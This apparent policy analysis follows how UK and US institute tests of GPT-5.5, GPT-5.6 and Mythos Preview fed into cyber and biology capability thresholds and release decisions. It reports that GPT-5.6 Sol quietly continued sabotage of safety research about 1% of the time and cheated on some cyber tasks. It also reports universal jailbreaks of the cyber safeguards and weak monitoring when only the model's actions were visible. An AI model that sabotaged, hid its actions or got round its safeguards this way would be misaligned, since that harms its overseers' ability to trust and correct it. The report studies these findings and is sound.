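CAISI found a smaller change. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on capture-the-flag challenges and a benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities. But when CAISI's experts questioned the model, they saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex in finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets. OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, so this finding was no reason to move GPT-5.5 up a level.

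In biology, CAISI and other parts of the US government tested whether GPT-5.5 could help experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. They found no broad increase in ability over a reduced-refusal version of GPT-5. This result complicates OpenAI's threshold decision, because the company had concluded in March that GPT-5 did not reach High in biology after all.

OpenAI had changed its mind about GPT-5 because of a randomised trial in a physical laboratory. In the trial, 5.2% of novices with access to AI models completed a set of virology procedures, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. In the same update, published in its GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI said it would not reconsider its decision to treat later, more capable models as High.

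CAISI's finding did not lead OpenAI to lower GPT-5.5's classification, with good reason, since the threshold concerns help for novices and CAISI tested help for experts. SecureBio found GPT-5.5 at or near the top of all models on expert-level knowledge. The laboratory trial, by contrast, persuaded OpenAI because it measured almost exactly what the threshold describes.

### The range results and chance

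Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate well. Suppose that the attempts are independent and that each has the same probability *p* of success. The exact 95% interval runs between two limits. For one success in ten, they come from these equations:

- At the lower limit, a model would succeed one or more times in only 2.5% of such tests, so 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, and *p* is about 0.3%.
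- At the upper limit, it would succeed once or not at all in only 2.5% of such tests, so (1 − *p*)¹⁰ + 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹ = 0.025, and *p* is about 45%.

The same method gives intervals for the other results on The Last Ones. The table includes two later figures for GPT-5.5. One is from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, which reports AISI's account of the test. The other is from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

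| Model | Attempts finished | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5, system card | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, reported by The Decoder | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, AISI in May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The result in the system card fits both a model that almost never finishes the attack and one that finishes it nearly half the time. It does not show that GPT-5.5 was worse than Mythos Preview. If two equally capable models finished four of 20 attempts between them, the split would be three to one or more uneven about 58% of the time. The result also does not show that GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten attempts in about one test out of three.

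AISI did not explain in its May post why GPT-5.5's result had changed, but all three figures fit within the first interval. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts partial progress. GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview each averaged around 22 steps.

A single success proves that the model can finish the attack, which matters because OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to what a model "can" do and sets no minimum success rate. An attacker, though, would care about the rate. Someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success if the rate is 10% per attempt, but only about a 3% chance if it is 0.3%. Failed attempts carry little risk when nobody is watching the network, but on a monitored one the first failure might alert the defenders.

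More attempts would narrow the intervals. Ten successes in 100 would give a range of about 5% to 18%. But AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), so a hundred attempts would be expensive. Both models were still improving as they approached that limit. Later in the year, AISI returned to the question of how much computing to allow in tests.

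A pre-release result can also go out of date without a new release. After its April report, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished the Cooling Tower range before.

### Weak networks and hardened targets

AISI judged that GPT-5.5's success on the range might mean it could carry out whole attacks by itself against "at least small-scale enterprise networks with weak security posture", once it had network access. The table compares the test with the two levels in OpenAI's framework.

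| | AISI's range | OpenAI's High | OpenAI's Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A small, weakly defended network | "Reasonably hardened" targets, for whole attacks | Hardened targets or many hardened, critical real-world systems |
| Weaknesses | Common ones, such as unpatched software and reused passwords | Any that are operationally relevant | Zero-days of all severity levels, or novel methods of attack |
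| Human help | Someone has already gained access to the network | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks | None, or only a general goal |

The result supports High because GPT-5.5 had to find and exploit a series of weaknesses across several machines, and the weaknesses were of kinds common in real companies. A model that can do this can do some of the skilled work that limits how many attacks a criminal group can run. Irregular reached a similar conclusion from its own tests, saying in language close to OpenAI's definition that the model might remove some bottlenecks by automating the discovery and exploitation of relevant vulnerabilities.

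Even so, the range result does not prove that GPT-5.5 had reached High. A weakly defended network is not a "reasonably hardened" target, so the result fits the part of the definition about vulnerabilities better than the part about whole attacks. In December, OpenAI had also described High more strictly, saying that models at that level could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully assist with "complex, stealthy" intrusions. AISI's range did not require stealth. This did not affect the decision, because OpenAI was already treating its models as High without proof.

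No result on the range could have required OpenAI to classify the model as Critical or ruled that classification out. Finishing the range in ten out of ten attempts would have shown that the model could reliably defeat a weak network, but not that it could break into a strong one. A model that failed every attempt might be poor at moving through a corporate network but still excellent at finding flaws in a browser. AISI's wording, "at least", leaves open how much stronger a target GPT-5.5 could defeat.

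OpenAI relied on a different test to rule out Critical. It set GPT-5.5 to find and exploit flaws in widely used, hardened software, including browsers, in campaigns lasting several days. A separate system checked each apparent success so that a crash alone would not count as an exploit. The model found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control over how a program behaved, but it did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. According to OpenAI, it was weakest at judging which leads to pursue and how to turn a crash into something useful.

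This test is much closer to the wording of Critical than AISI's range, and it makes OpenAI's decision reasonable. But OpenAI stated flatly that the model lacked the Critical ability, while warning that all its evaluations give only a lower bound on capability. OpenAI alone decides how much evidence each level requires. It had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that threshold out, but for Critical it accepted the model's failure in its own tests as enough to rule the threshold out.

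An institute would have had a better chance of challenging the decision with tests on hardened targets. CAISI had already come close to this when it used GPT-5.3-Codex to look for new bugs in real software. In April, AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, because undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. By May, its narrower tasks had the same problem, as the newer Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest ones on every attempt, even with a small computing budget.

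### An unconfirmed repair

AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited material for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model worked as an agent.

OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but it does not describe them or say which were responses to AISI's attack. AISI could not check whether the final version stopped the jailbreak, because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it remained committed to working with AISI on safeguards.

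OpenAI also reports that the final safeguards blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified from its external red-teaming campaigns. The card describes those campaigns separately from AISI's test, so this does not show that AISI's jailbreak had stopped working. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group still found, without AISI's confirmation, that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. The group may have had unpublished evidence.

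In 2025, AISI and OpenAI went through repeated rounds of attack and repair over several months. This time, OpenAI released the model before they had completed one full round. The technical fault may have been an honest mistake, but if AISI could have delayed the release until it had retested the safeguards, OpenAI would have had to correct the fault first.

### Similar scores, different releases

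Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with cyber abilities like Mythos Preview's, according to Axios. GPT-5.5 came out 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and performed about as well on AISI's tests. Yet Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available and reserved the most dangerous cyber functions for vetted users.

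The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may have been more cautious than necessary, or may have limited the release partly because it was short of computing power. Sceptics have also pointed out, as the research group Epoch AI notes, that GPT-5.5's launch did not cause a cyber catastrophe. That is weak evidence about the model's abilities, because OpenAI had restricted the uses most likely to cause such a catastrophe.

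The two models may also have differed in a way that AISI's tests could not detect. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself, while OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 could not produce a complete exploit against comparable software. The companies used different tests, so the comparison is rough. But if both accounts are right, Mythos Preview was much closer than GPT-5.5 to OpenAI's Critical threshold, yet its ability to exploit these flaws did not trigger any threshold under Anthropic's policy.

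The table applies the same four questions to each release.

| Model | What the institutes found | What the developer decided | Did the finding change the decision? | What the institutes could not compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | AISI: a universal jailbreak. CAISI: new bugs in real software | High as a precaution; public release | No sign of it; OpenAI cites its own three benchmarks | A place for CAISI's finding in the ability assessment, or a repair before release |
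| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI: first model to finish its 32-step range | Restricted release, outside any threshold | Possibly some reinforcement; Anthropic cites its own tests | A cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy, or continued restriction |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI: one success on the range and a universal jailbreak. CAISI: marginal cyber gain, no broad gain in biology | High, below Critical; public release with restricted functions | No sign that it changed the threshold call; safeguard updates followed the jailbreak | A delay until AISI had confirmed the repair |

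The institutes may have influenced the terms of GPT-5.5's release. OpenAI allowed only vetted users to search for vulnerabilities on a large scale or chain exploits, and said the results of its capability testing had led it to focus on these dangers. It did not say whose results these were. AISI's range and CAISI's expert probing covered related abilities, but so did OpenAI's own tests and Irregular's.

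## May to August 2026, wider US agreements and a release limited at government request

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies at the US government's request. The request did not come from CAISI, and OpenAI kept the model at the same threshold levels throughout. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to set a cyber threshold of their own.

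### The agreements of 5 May

By early May, CAISI had testing agreements with five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect what MeriTalk called Trump administration priorities. NIST attributed these priorities to directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and to the AI Action Plan, in which the White House had told CAISI to test Chinese models.

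The announcement is more specific about access than the 2024 one. According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, though this wording leaves open whether the agreements require it. Specialists from across government may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of agencies that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Because CAISI's own remit covers only unclassified evaluations, this matters most for agencies with secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, which could test a model on terms CAISI had negotiated.

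CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, counting tests before and after release, but few are public. It had issued two joint reports with AISI and three assessments of Chinese models, and developers' system cards briefly described a few more tests. For most of the evaluations, outsiders know neither the model nor the result, so they cannot tell whether any result contradicted a developer's judgment about whether a model had reached a capability threshold.

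Otherwise the announcement leaves open much the same questions as the one in 2024, including how early a developer must provide a model and who can stop CAISI from publishing a result. It also does not specify whether a developer must provide every major model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

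NIST described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, an executive order gave the most important new decision to the National Security Agency (NSA).

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) three days later. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to design a system that would work as follows:

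1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. They also work out the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, in consultation with other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
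4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". A draft of the order had reportedly allowed 90 days.
5. The developer and the government together select the partners that will have early access, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

The last three steps are voluntary. The 30 days come before the first release to partners, not the public release, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

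The second step is ambiguous because the order gives the NSA director "such a determination", which could mean setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model has crossed it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) and Tech Policy Press both interpreted it as a decision about particular models, but grammatically the phrase refers at least as easily to the threshold. If the director does both, one official sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it.

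The order does not mention CAISI. It mentions NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only as the channel through which the other agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, and Washington Technology reports that the first draft lacked even that reference. The order's list of officials whom the NSA director should consult on the determination itself includes nobody from Commerce. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thought it notable that an intelligence agency would make the final decision instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

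CAISI may still do much of the practical work. It holds the agreements with developers, and NSA specialists reviewed transcripts from its tests of o1 in 2024. But the order gives it no independent role in setting the threshold.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but they keep the powers they have under other laws, which a later section of the order expressly preserves.

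### Two thresholds for one model

The government's threshold exists alongside those of the developers and does not replace them. The table compares it with OpenAI's cyber thresholds.

| | Covered frontier model | OpenAI's High and Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the level | Federal agencies, led by the NSA | OpenAI |
| Who decides that a model has reached it | The director of the NSA | OpenAI |
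| Can outsiders read the standard? | No, the benchmark is classified | Yes |
| What follows | The developer may offer early access and choose partners with the government | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |

A model could cross one threshold without crossing the other. If the NSA found an OpenAI model to be covered, OpenAI would not have to reclassify it under its own framework. A developer could also have a covered model and no cyber threshold, as Anthropic might have had with Mythos Preview in April.

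The NSA's judgement could still influence a developer's. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers, and a company that has seen a classified finding of serious cyber ability would find it awkward to rate the model below High. Outsiders would struggle to detect this influence because the finding would be secret and the company could cite its own tests.

The government's threshold also covers only cyberattacks. The order sets no threshold for biological weapons or for AI that speeds up AI research, so CAISI's voluntary testing remained the main federal check on developers' thresholds in those areas.

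### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that the government could restrict a model without new licensing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter of 12 June in which the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic staff. Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority, which came from export control law, plausible but the facts unclear.

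The dispute concerned a technique for getting security research out of Fable 5. According to Techopedia, Anthropic argued that the research was routine defensive work and that the same technique worked on other companies' models. Anthropic nevertheless retrained a classifier to block the technique, and CAISI verified that it did so in more than 99% of attempts. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce then relaxed the controls and that Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5.

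If Techopedia's account is right, CAISI's test had more immediate commercial consequences than any of its earlier findings, because the Commerce Department had already forced the model off the market and needed evidence that it could return. CAISI could not have imposed or lifted the restriction itself. The test examined a safeguard, and there is no sign that it affected any of Anthropic's thresholds.

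### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before releasing it, including at meetings between Sam Altman and the White House in early June. On 24 June, Altman told staff that the company would begin with a limited preview because the federal government had asked for one, according to The Information.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

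Lutnick spoke to Altman on the Wednesday. According to Axios, he wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model. Techopedia reported this as a warning not to release GPT-5.6 publicly without prior approval.

The preview began on 26 June with the three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. About 20 companies had access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

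OpenAI and its chief executive described this process differently. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI was notifying the government. According to The Decoder, Altman wrote in a staff memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it supplied names and the government gave feedback.

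OpenAI complied but publicly argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. It called the preview the strongest path to a wide release within weeks.

### The grounds for the request

The administration gave security as its general reason, and Quartz (2026) reported that it wanted to test new models before a wider release. Axios's source said the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

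That comparison was reasonable. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of building exploits for the software that runs code in Chrome, while using about a third as many output tokens. AISI's results, which OpenAI published two weeks later, also support it. But GPT-5.5 had also roughly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's tests in April, and OpenAI had released it to everyone, with no known request to limit the release. The government's attitude seems to have changed at least as much as the models did between April and June.

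"Mythos-like" is also not a threshold. The agencies had until 1 August to develop the government's benchmark, so in June there was no official threshold for GPT-5.6 to meet. The request did not depend on OpenAI's own thresholds either, since OpenAI had placed the model below Critical and its framework allowed a public release with safeguards.

OpenAI wrote that it had chosen stronger safeguards and a phased release because benchmarks cannot capture every way people may use a model, and because of the "broader step change" in ability. Some of the caution may therefore have been OpenAI's own. The limit of about 20 approved companies was clearly the government's, since OpenAI said it had not wanted a process like that.

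It is harder to know how free OpenAI was to refuse. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models off the market 12 days before Altman told his staff about the preview, and OpenAI would have known this. But Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the department acted, so fear of the same treatment cannot fully explain its cooperation.

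### CAISI's tests before the wide release

After the preview began, CAISI ran additional tests on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official disputed the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the executive order's clause on licensing and said the tests and meetings were voluntary. This was legally correct, because nobody had ordered OpenAI to do anything. But the statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo about customer-by-customer approval, or with Lutnick's reported wish for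 every relevant part of government to approve the model.

CAISI's part in the decision is unclear because neither CAISI nor OpenAI has published the scope or results of the additional tests. The results may have reassured officials, or officials may have been waiting mainly for OpenAI to tighten its safeguards. OpenAI had already announced its decisions on capability thresholds when the preview began, which suggests that CAISI's work mattered more to the government than to OpenAI.

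### What OpenAI changed between the two cards

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) with the limited release on 26 June and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) with the general release on 9 July. The table shows the main similarities and differences.

| | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High, below Critical | Same |
| Biology and chemistry | High, below Critical | Same |
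| AI self-improvement | Below High | Same |
| Safeguards judged sufficient for | The preview | General release |
| AISI's results | None | Cyber ability, alignment, monitoring and safeguards |
| CAISI's results | None | None |
| Strictness of Sol's cyber safeguards | No comparison given | Block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier models' safeguards |
| High-risk cyber material that the monitor caught in tests | 81.6% | 80.6% |
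| Access to the most sensitive cyber functions | Vetted users | Vetted users with extra account security, and new limits on high-risk organisations and countries |

None of the threshold decisions changed. OpenAI's decision on biology was again precautionary, because the models had passed its warning scores on three of four tests, and it said laboratory trials might eventually reverse it. OpenAI was more definite about cybersecurity. In February it had said only that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High, but now it wrote that even the smaller Terra and Luna "do reach our High threshold". An institute could no longer affect that decision by finding more evidence of ordinary hacking skill, so the only open question in cybersecurity was whether models had reached Critical.

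OpenAI answered it mainly with the same kind of test on hardened software that it had used for GPT-5.5. Sol got further than GPT-5.5, in one case gaining controlled use of a memory flaw that the earlier model could only turn into a crash. But Sol never produced a complete working exploit by itself, and OpenAI counted this as evidence against a Critical rating.

The security company Irregular also found weaknesses in Sol's performance against hardened targets, but its results were less reassuring. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that involve finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. One flaw it found would let users with read-only access change or delete data in a widely used database. Irregular judged Sol about as capable as GPT-5.5 or slightly more so.

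On this evidence, placing Sol below Critical was defensible. OpenAI phased the release because it still had doubts, but it did not rate Sol Critical as a precaution. Six weeks later it did so for Astra, also before it had firm evidence.

The terms of release changed more than the threshold decisions did. OpenAI described its stricter cyber blocking as a "more conservative approach" while it strengthened the system against attackers who adapt, and accepted that harmless users would get more refusals. The tenfold figure compares Sol with earlier models, not the preview, so some of the tightening may have been in place by 26 June. The monitor's score on OpenAI's own test set barely changed between the system cards.

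The new limits on high-risk organisations and countries are consistent with the administration's concern about hostile states, but OpenAI does not say that anyone in government asked for them.

### AISI's findings on GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave AISI early access to Sol, and AISI found it stronger than GPT-5.5 at cyberattacks. On expert-level hacking challenges, Sol scored 95.0% ± 9.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% ± 11.6. Sol finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6.

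The result on the range is better evidence of progress than the April results were, but the sample is still small. With seven successes in ten runs, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 35% to 93%. If two equally able models finished nine of 20 attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would happen about 7% of the time.

AISI also used a newer range called Doing Life, which has 23 steps, antivirus software on every computer and no outdated network protocols. Sol reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 1 of 10, but neither finished. The extra protection brings the test slightly closer to the "reasonably hardened" targets in OpenAI's definition of High, though AISI judged the two ranges similar in overall difficulty. AISI reached almost the same conclusion as it had for GPT-5.5, that Sol could attack at least small company networks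 with weak security once given access.

This finding was consistent with OpenAI's judgment. As in April, it could not show whether the model had reached the Critical threshold.

OpenAI did narrow one claim about its models' abilities. In the preview card's section on cyber safety training, it wrote that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. In the same passage of the later card, it changed the second half of that comparison to "reliably carrying out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The new wording is less reassuring because it doesn't rule out reliable attacks on weak targets, which is what AISI had found. But OpenAI had used part of the phrase in its launch post on 26 June, and it kept the older wording in the later card's introduction, so AISI may have had nothing to do with the edit.

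AISI's tests of the safeguards produced the most troubling results. In every round, its testers found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as discovering flaws and building exploits, and the jailbreaks did not seem to make the model less capable. AISI had the same kind of inside access as in 2025 and could see in real time how the classifiers labelled its attempts.

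AISI got past the safeguards despite extensive testing by OpenAI and four private organisations. OpenAI had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, and its repairs had cut the success rate of the best one from 10% to zero. The four organisations had worked on the safeguards from 3 June with access similar to AISI's, and OpenAI had dealt with everything they found.

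By the launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI released the models anyway, reasoning that an attacker would need dozens or hundreds of successful exchanges to do serious harm and that its other defences would interrupt the attempt. One of AISI's jailbreaks had worked throughout a long task, which is evidence against relying too heavily on that argument.

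AISI's findings clearly led to repairs, and its warning about further jailbreaks may also have encouraged OpenAI to block more strictly. But AISI could not make OpenAI delay the release until AISI's testers had failed to break in. The US request may have helped AISI. OpenAI does not date AISI's tests, but their results appear only in the second card, so the 13-day preview may have given AISI time to finish testing, or OpenAI time to respond.

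AISI examined two subjects that have no threshold in OpenAI's framework. One was whether Sol would sabotage research on AI safety. AISI found no confirmed case when Sol started from scratch. When AISI placed Sol in the middle of sabotage, it actively continued about 1% of the time, usually without telling the user.

The other was whether people can monitor the model. AISI found that monitors worked well if they could read Sol's reasoning and much less well if they saw only its actions. In AISI's cyber tests, the model tried to cheat in 12% of samples. On one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI, a minor precursor to the agent incidents of July. OpenAI had not written a threshold that covered such findings, so even serious ones could not put a model over one.

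### A framework that nobody outside could read

The agencies finalised the voluntary framework on 3 August, the first working day after the order's deadline. CBS News reported in September that the framework was still unpublished.

The order did not require the framework to be kept secret. Section 3 makes the benchmark classified but describes the framework only as voluntary and designed with developers. While the framework was unpublished, companies outside the discussions could not easily learn what the government would expect of them. Outsiders could not check whether the agencies had kept to the 30-day limit, how they chose trusted partners, or whether CAISI had a defined role.

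OpenAI had accepted the restrictions on GPT-5.6 partly because it hoped to get a "repeatable process for future model releases". It may have got one, but outsiders could not compare it with the process improvised in June.

### Voluntary in name, or too weak

Some critics see the arrangement as de facto licensing. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune, before the GPT-5.6 preview, that the government was turning existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that since Mythos the country had had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan also report the worry that officials could favour some companies over others, because there are no published criteria and no way to appeal.

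The events of June support much of this. OpenAI delayed a product that its own framework allowed it to sell, and the government had a say in who could buy it. Because no official had formally ordered the delay, OpenAI had no order to challenge in court. However, the restriction lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI shaped its terms through negotiation, which a company facing a real licensing authority might not have been able to do.

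Others worry that a voluntary system is too weak. The Congressional Research Service says the system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks. It suggests that Congress might consider whether to require testing before release.

Thirty days should be long enough for most of the tests AISI has described. Participation is the more serious problem. OpenAI wanted good relations with the administration and had a commercial reason to get its model approved quickly, but a developer that cared less about either could decline to take part. The government would then have to let the release go ahead or use something as blunt as the export controls on Anthropic.

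These two criticisms are compatible, because the government put heavy pressure on one company in June without having any rule it could apply to all of them. The result was mixed for the institutes. CAISI's test results reached people who could delay a release, but officials in the White House and the Commerce Department decided what to do with the results and did not have to explain how they had weighed them.

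The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organisation, objects that one agency both sets the standard and judges models by it. The Treasury and CISA share the work on the benchmark, so the objection applies most strongly to the NSA director's determination. The NSA is also likely to use some of the models it assesses. Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

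The same objection applies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own thresholds. But the companies publish the wording, so outsiders can argue about whether a simulated network counts as a "reasonably hardened" target. Only people with security clearance can have that argument about a classified benchmark. The government could have separated the two jobs by letting the NSA set the threshold and CAISI run the tests, since CAISI already had agreements with five developers.

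Test questions need to stay secret, and AISI keeps many of its own private. An agency can still publish a general description of the threshold, as OpenAI does, and the rules for taking part.

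## July to November 2026, test budgets, agent incidents and new model releases

While US agencies were designing their classified cyber threshold, AISI published evidence that a model's score on cyber tests depends heavily on how much computing power it is allowed to use. A month later, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported similar incidents. In September, OpenAI released the first model it rated Critical, and news emerged that Anthropic had withheld a new model from AISI until after releasing it.

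### Scores that depend on the budget

A tester sets a maximum number of tokens for each attempt at a task, and a model that reaches it before finishing fails. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores change when that maximum rises. All five researchers work at AISI. They gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted each task ten times and could keep submitting new answers. In half the attempts, it learned whether each answer was right. The researchers also used AISI's earlier results for 71 hacking challenges and The Last Ones.

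For pass-or-fail tasks, they recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it first succeeded. The score at a budget of *t* tokens is then:

*S*(*t*) = attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens ÷ all attempts

This gives a curve instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is a lower bound on the model's ability. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the usual maximum to the study's maximum.

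| Test | Usual maximum, tokens | Maximum in the study | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench, computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| HealthBench, medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

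Scores on the first two tests rose little because testers already use large budgets for them. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of the research, reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved scores on software tasks by about 25%. The mathematics result is imprecise because the test had only 12 problems.

The hacking results matter most for developers' thresholds. All ten models that took the hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens for any model to solve. Newer models also gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a fixed budget may understate the newest models' capabilities most.

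### The same model below and above a level

AISI expresses a model's hacking ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours when the token limit was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million.

Suppose a developer promised stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon of two hours or more. Tested on the small budget, this model would fall well below that threshold, and the developer could release it without the safeguards. Tested on the large budget, the same model would reach twice the threshold and need the safeguards, only because the tester spent more.

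No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 20 million tokens would have recorded no successes, even for the version of Mythos Preview that finished 6 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million.

AISI's earlier estimates had the same weakness. It calculated that models' cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months using 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper.

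### What a failed test can show

A failed test is much weaker evidence than a success. It supports deciding that a model has not reached a threshold only if more computing would probably not have helped. Testers can check this by seeing whether the model's score levels off as the token budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" in a similar way. Even a score that has levelled off doesn't prove that the model is below the threshold, because it might do better with other tools or with several shorter attempts.

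The budgets in these tests are not enormous. In its March work with Irregular, AISI found that an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most of the expense of a full evaluation comes from running many tasks many times, but a criminal group with one target could easily afford a few attempts. Real attackers' limited budgets are therefore not a good reason for a threshold to exclude what a model can do at this level of spending.

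The study included no tests on biological weapons, so it is less clear how far the finding applies to them. AISI found the largest benefits where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. A novice working with a pathogen gets slower and less certain feedback.

MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarised AISI's warning that lower-budget tests could distort decisions about risk and release. AISI wrote that "leading providers" were already helping to improve how people test and report on agents, but it did not name them or describe what they had changed.

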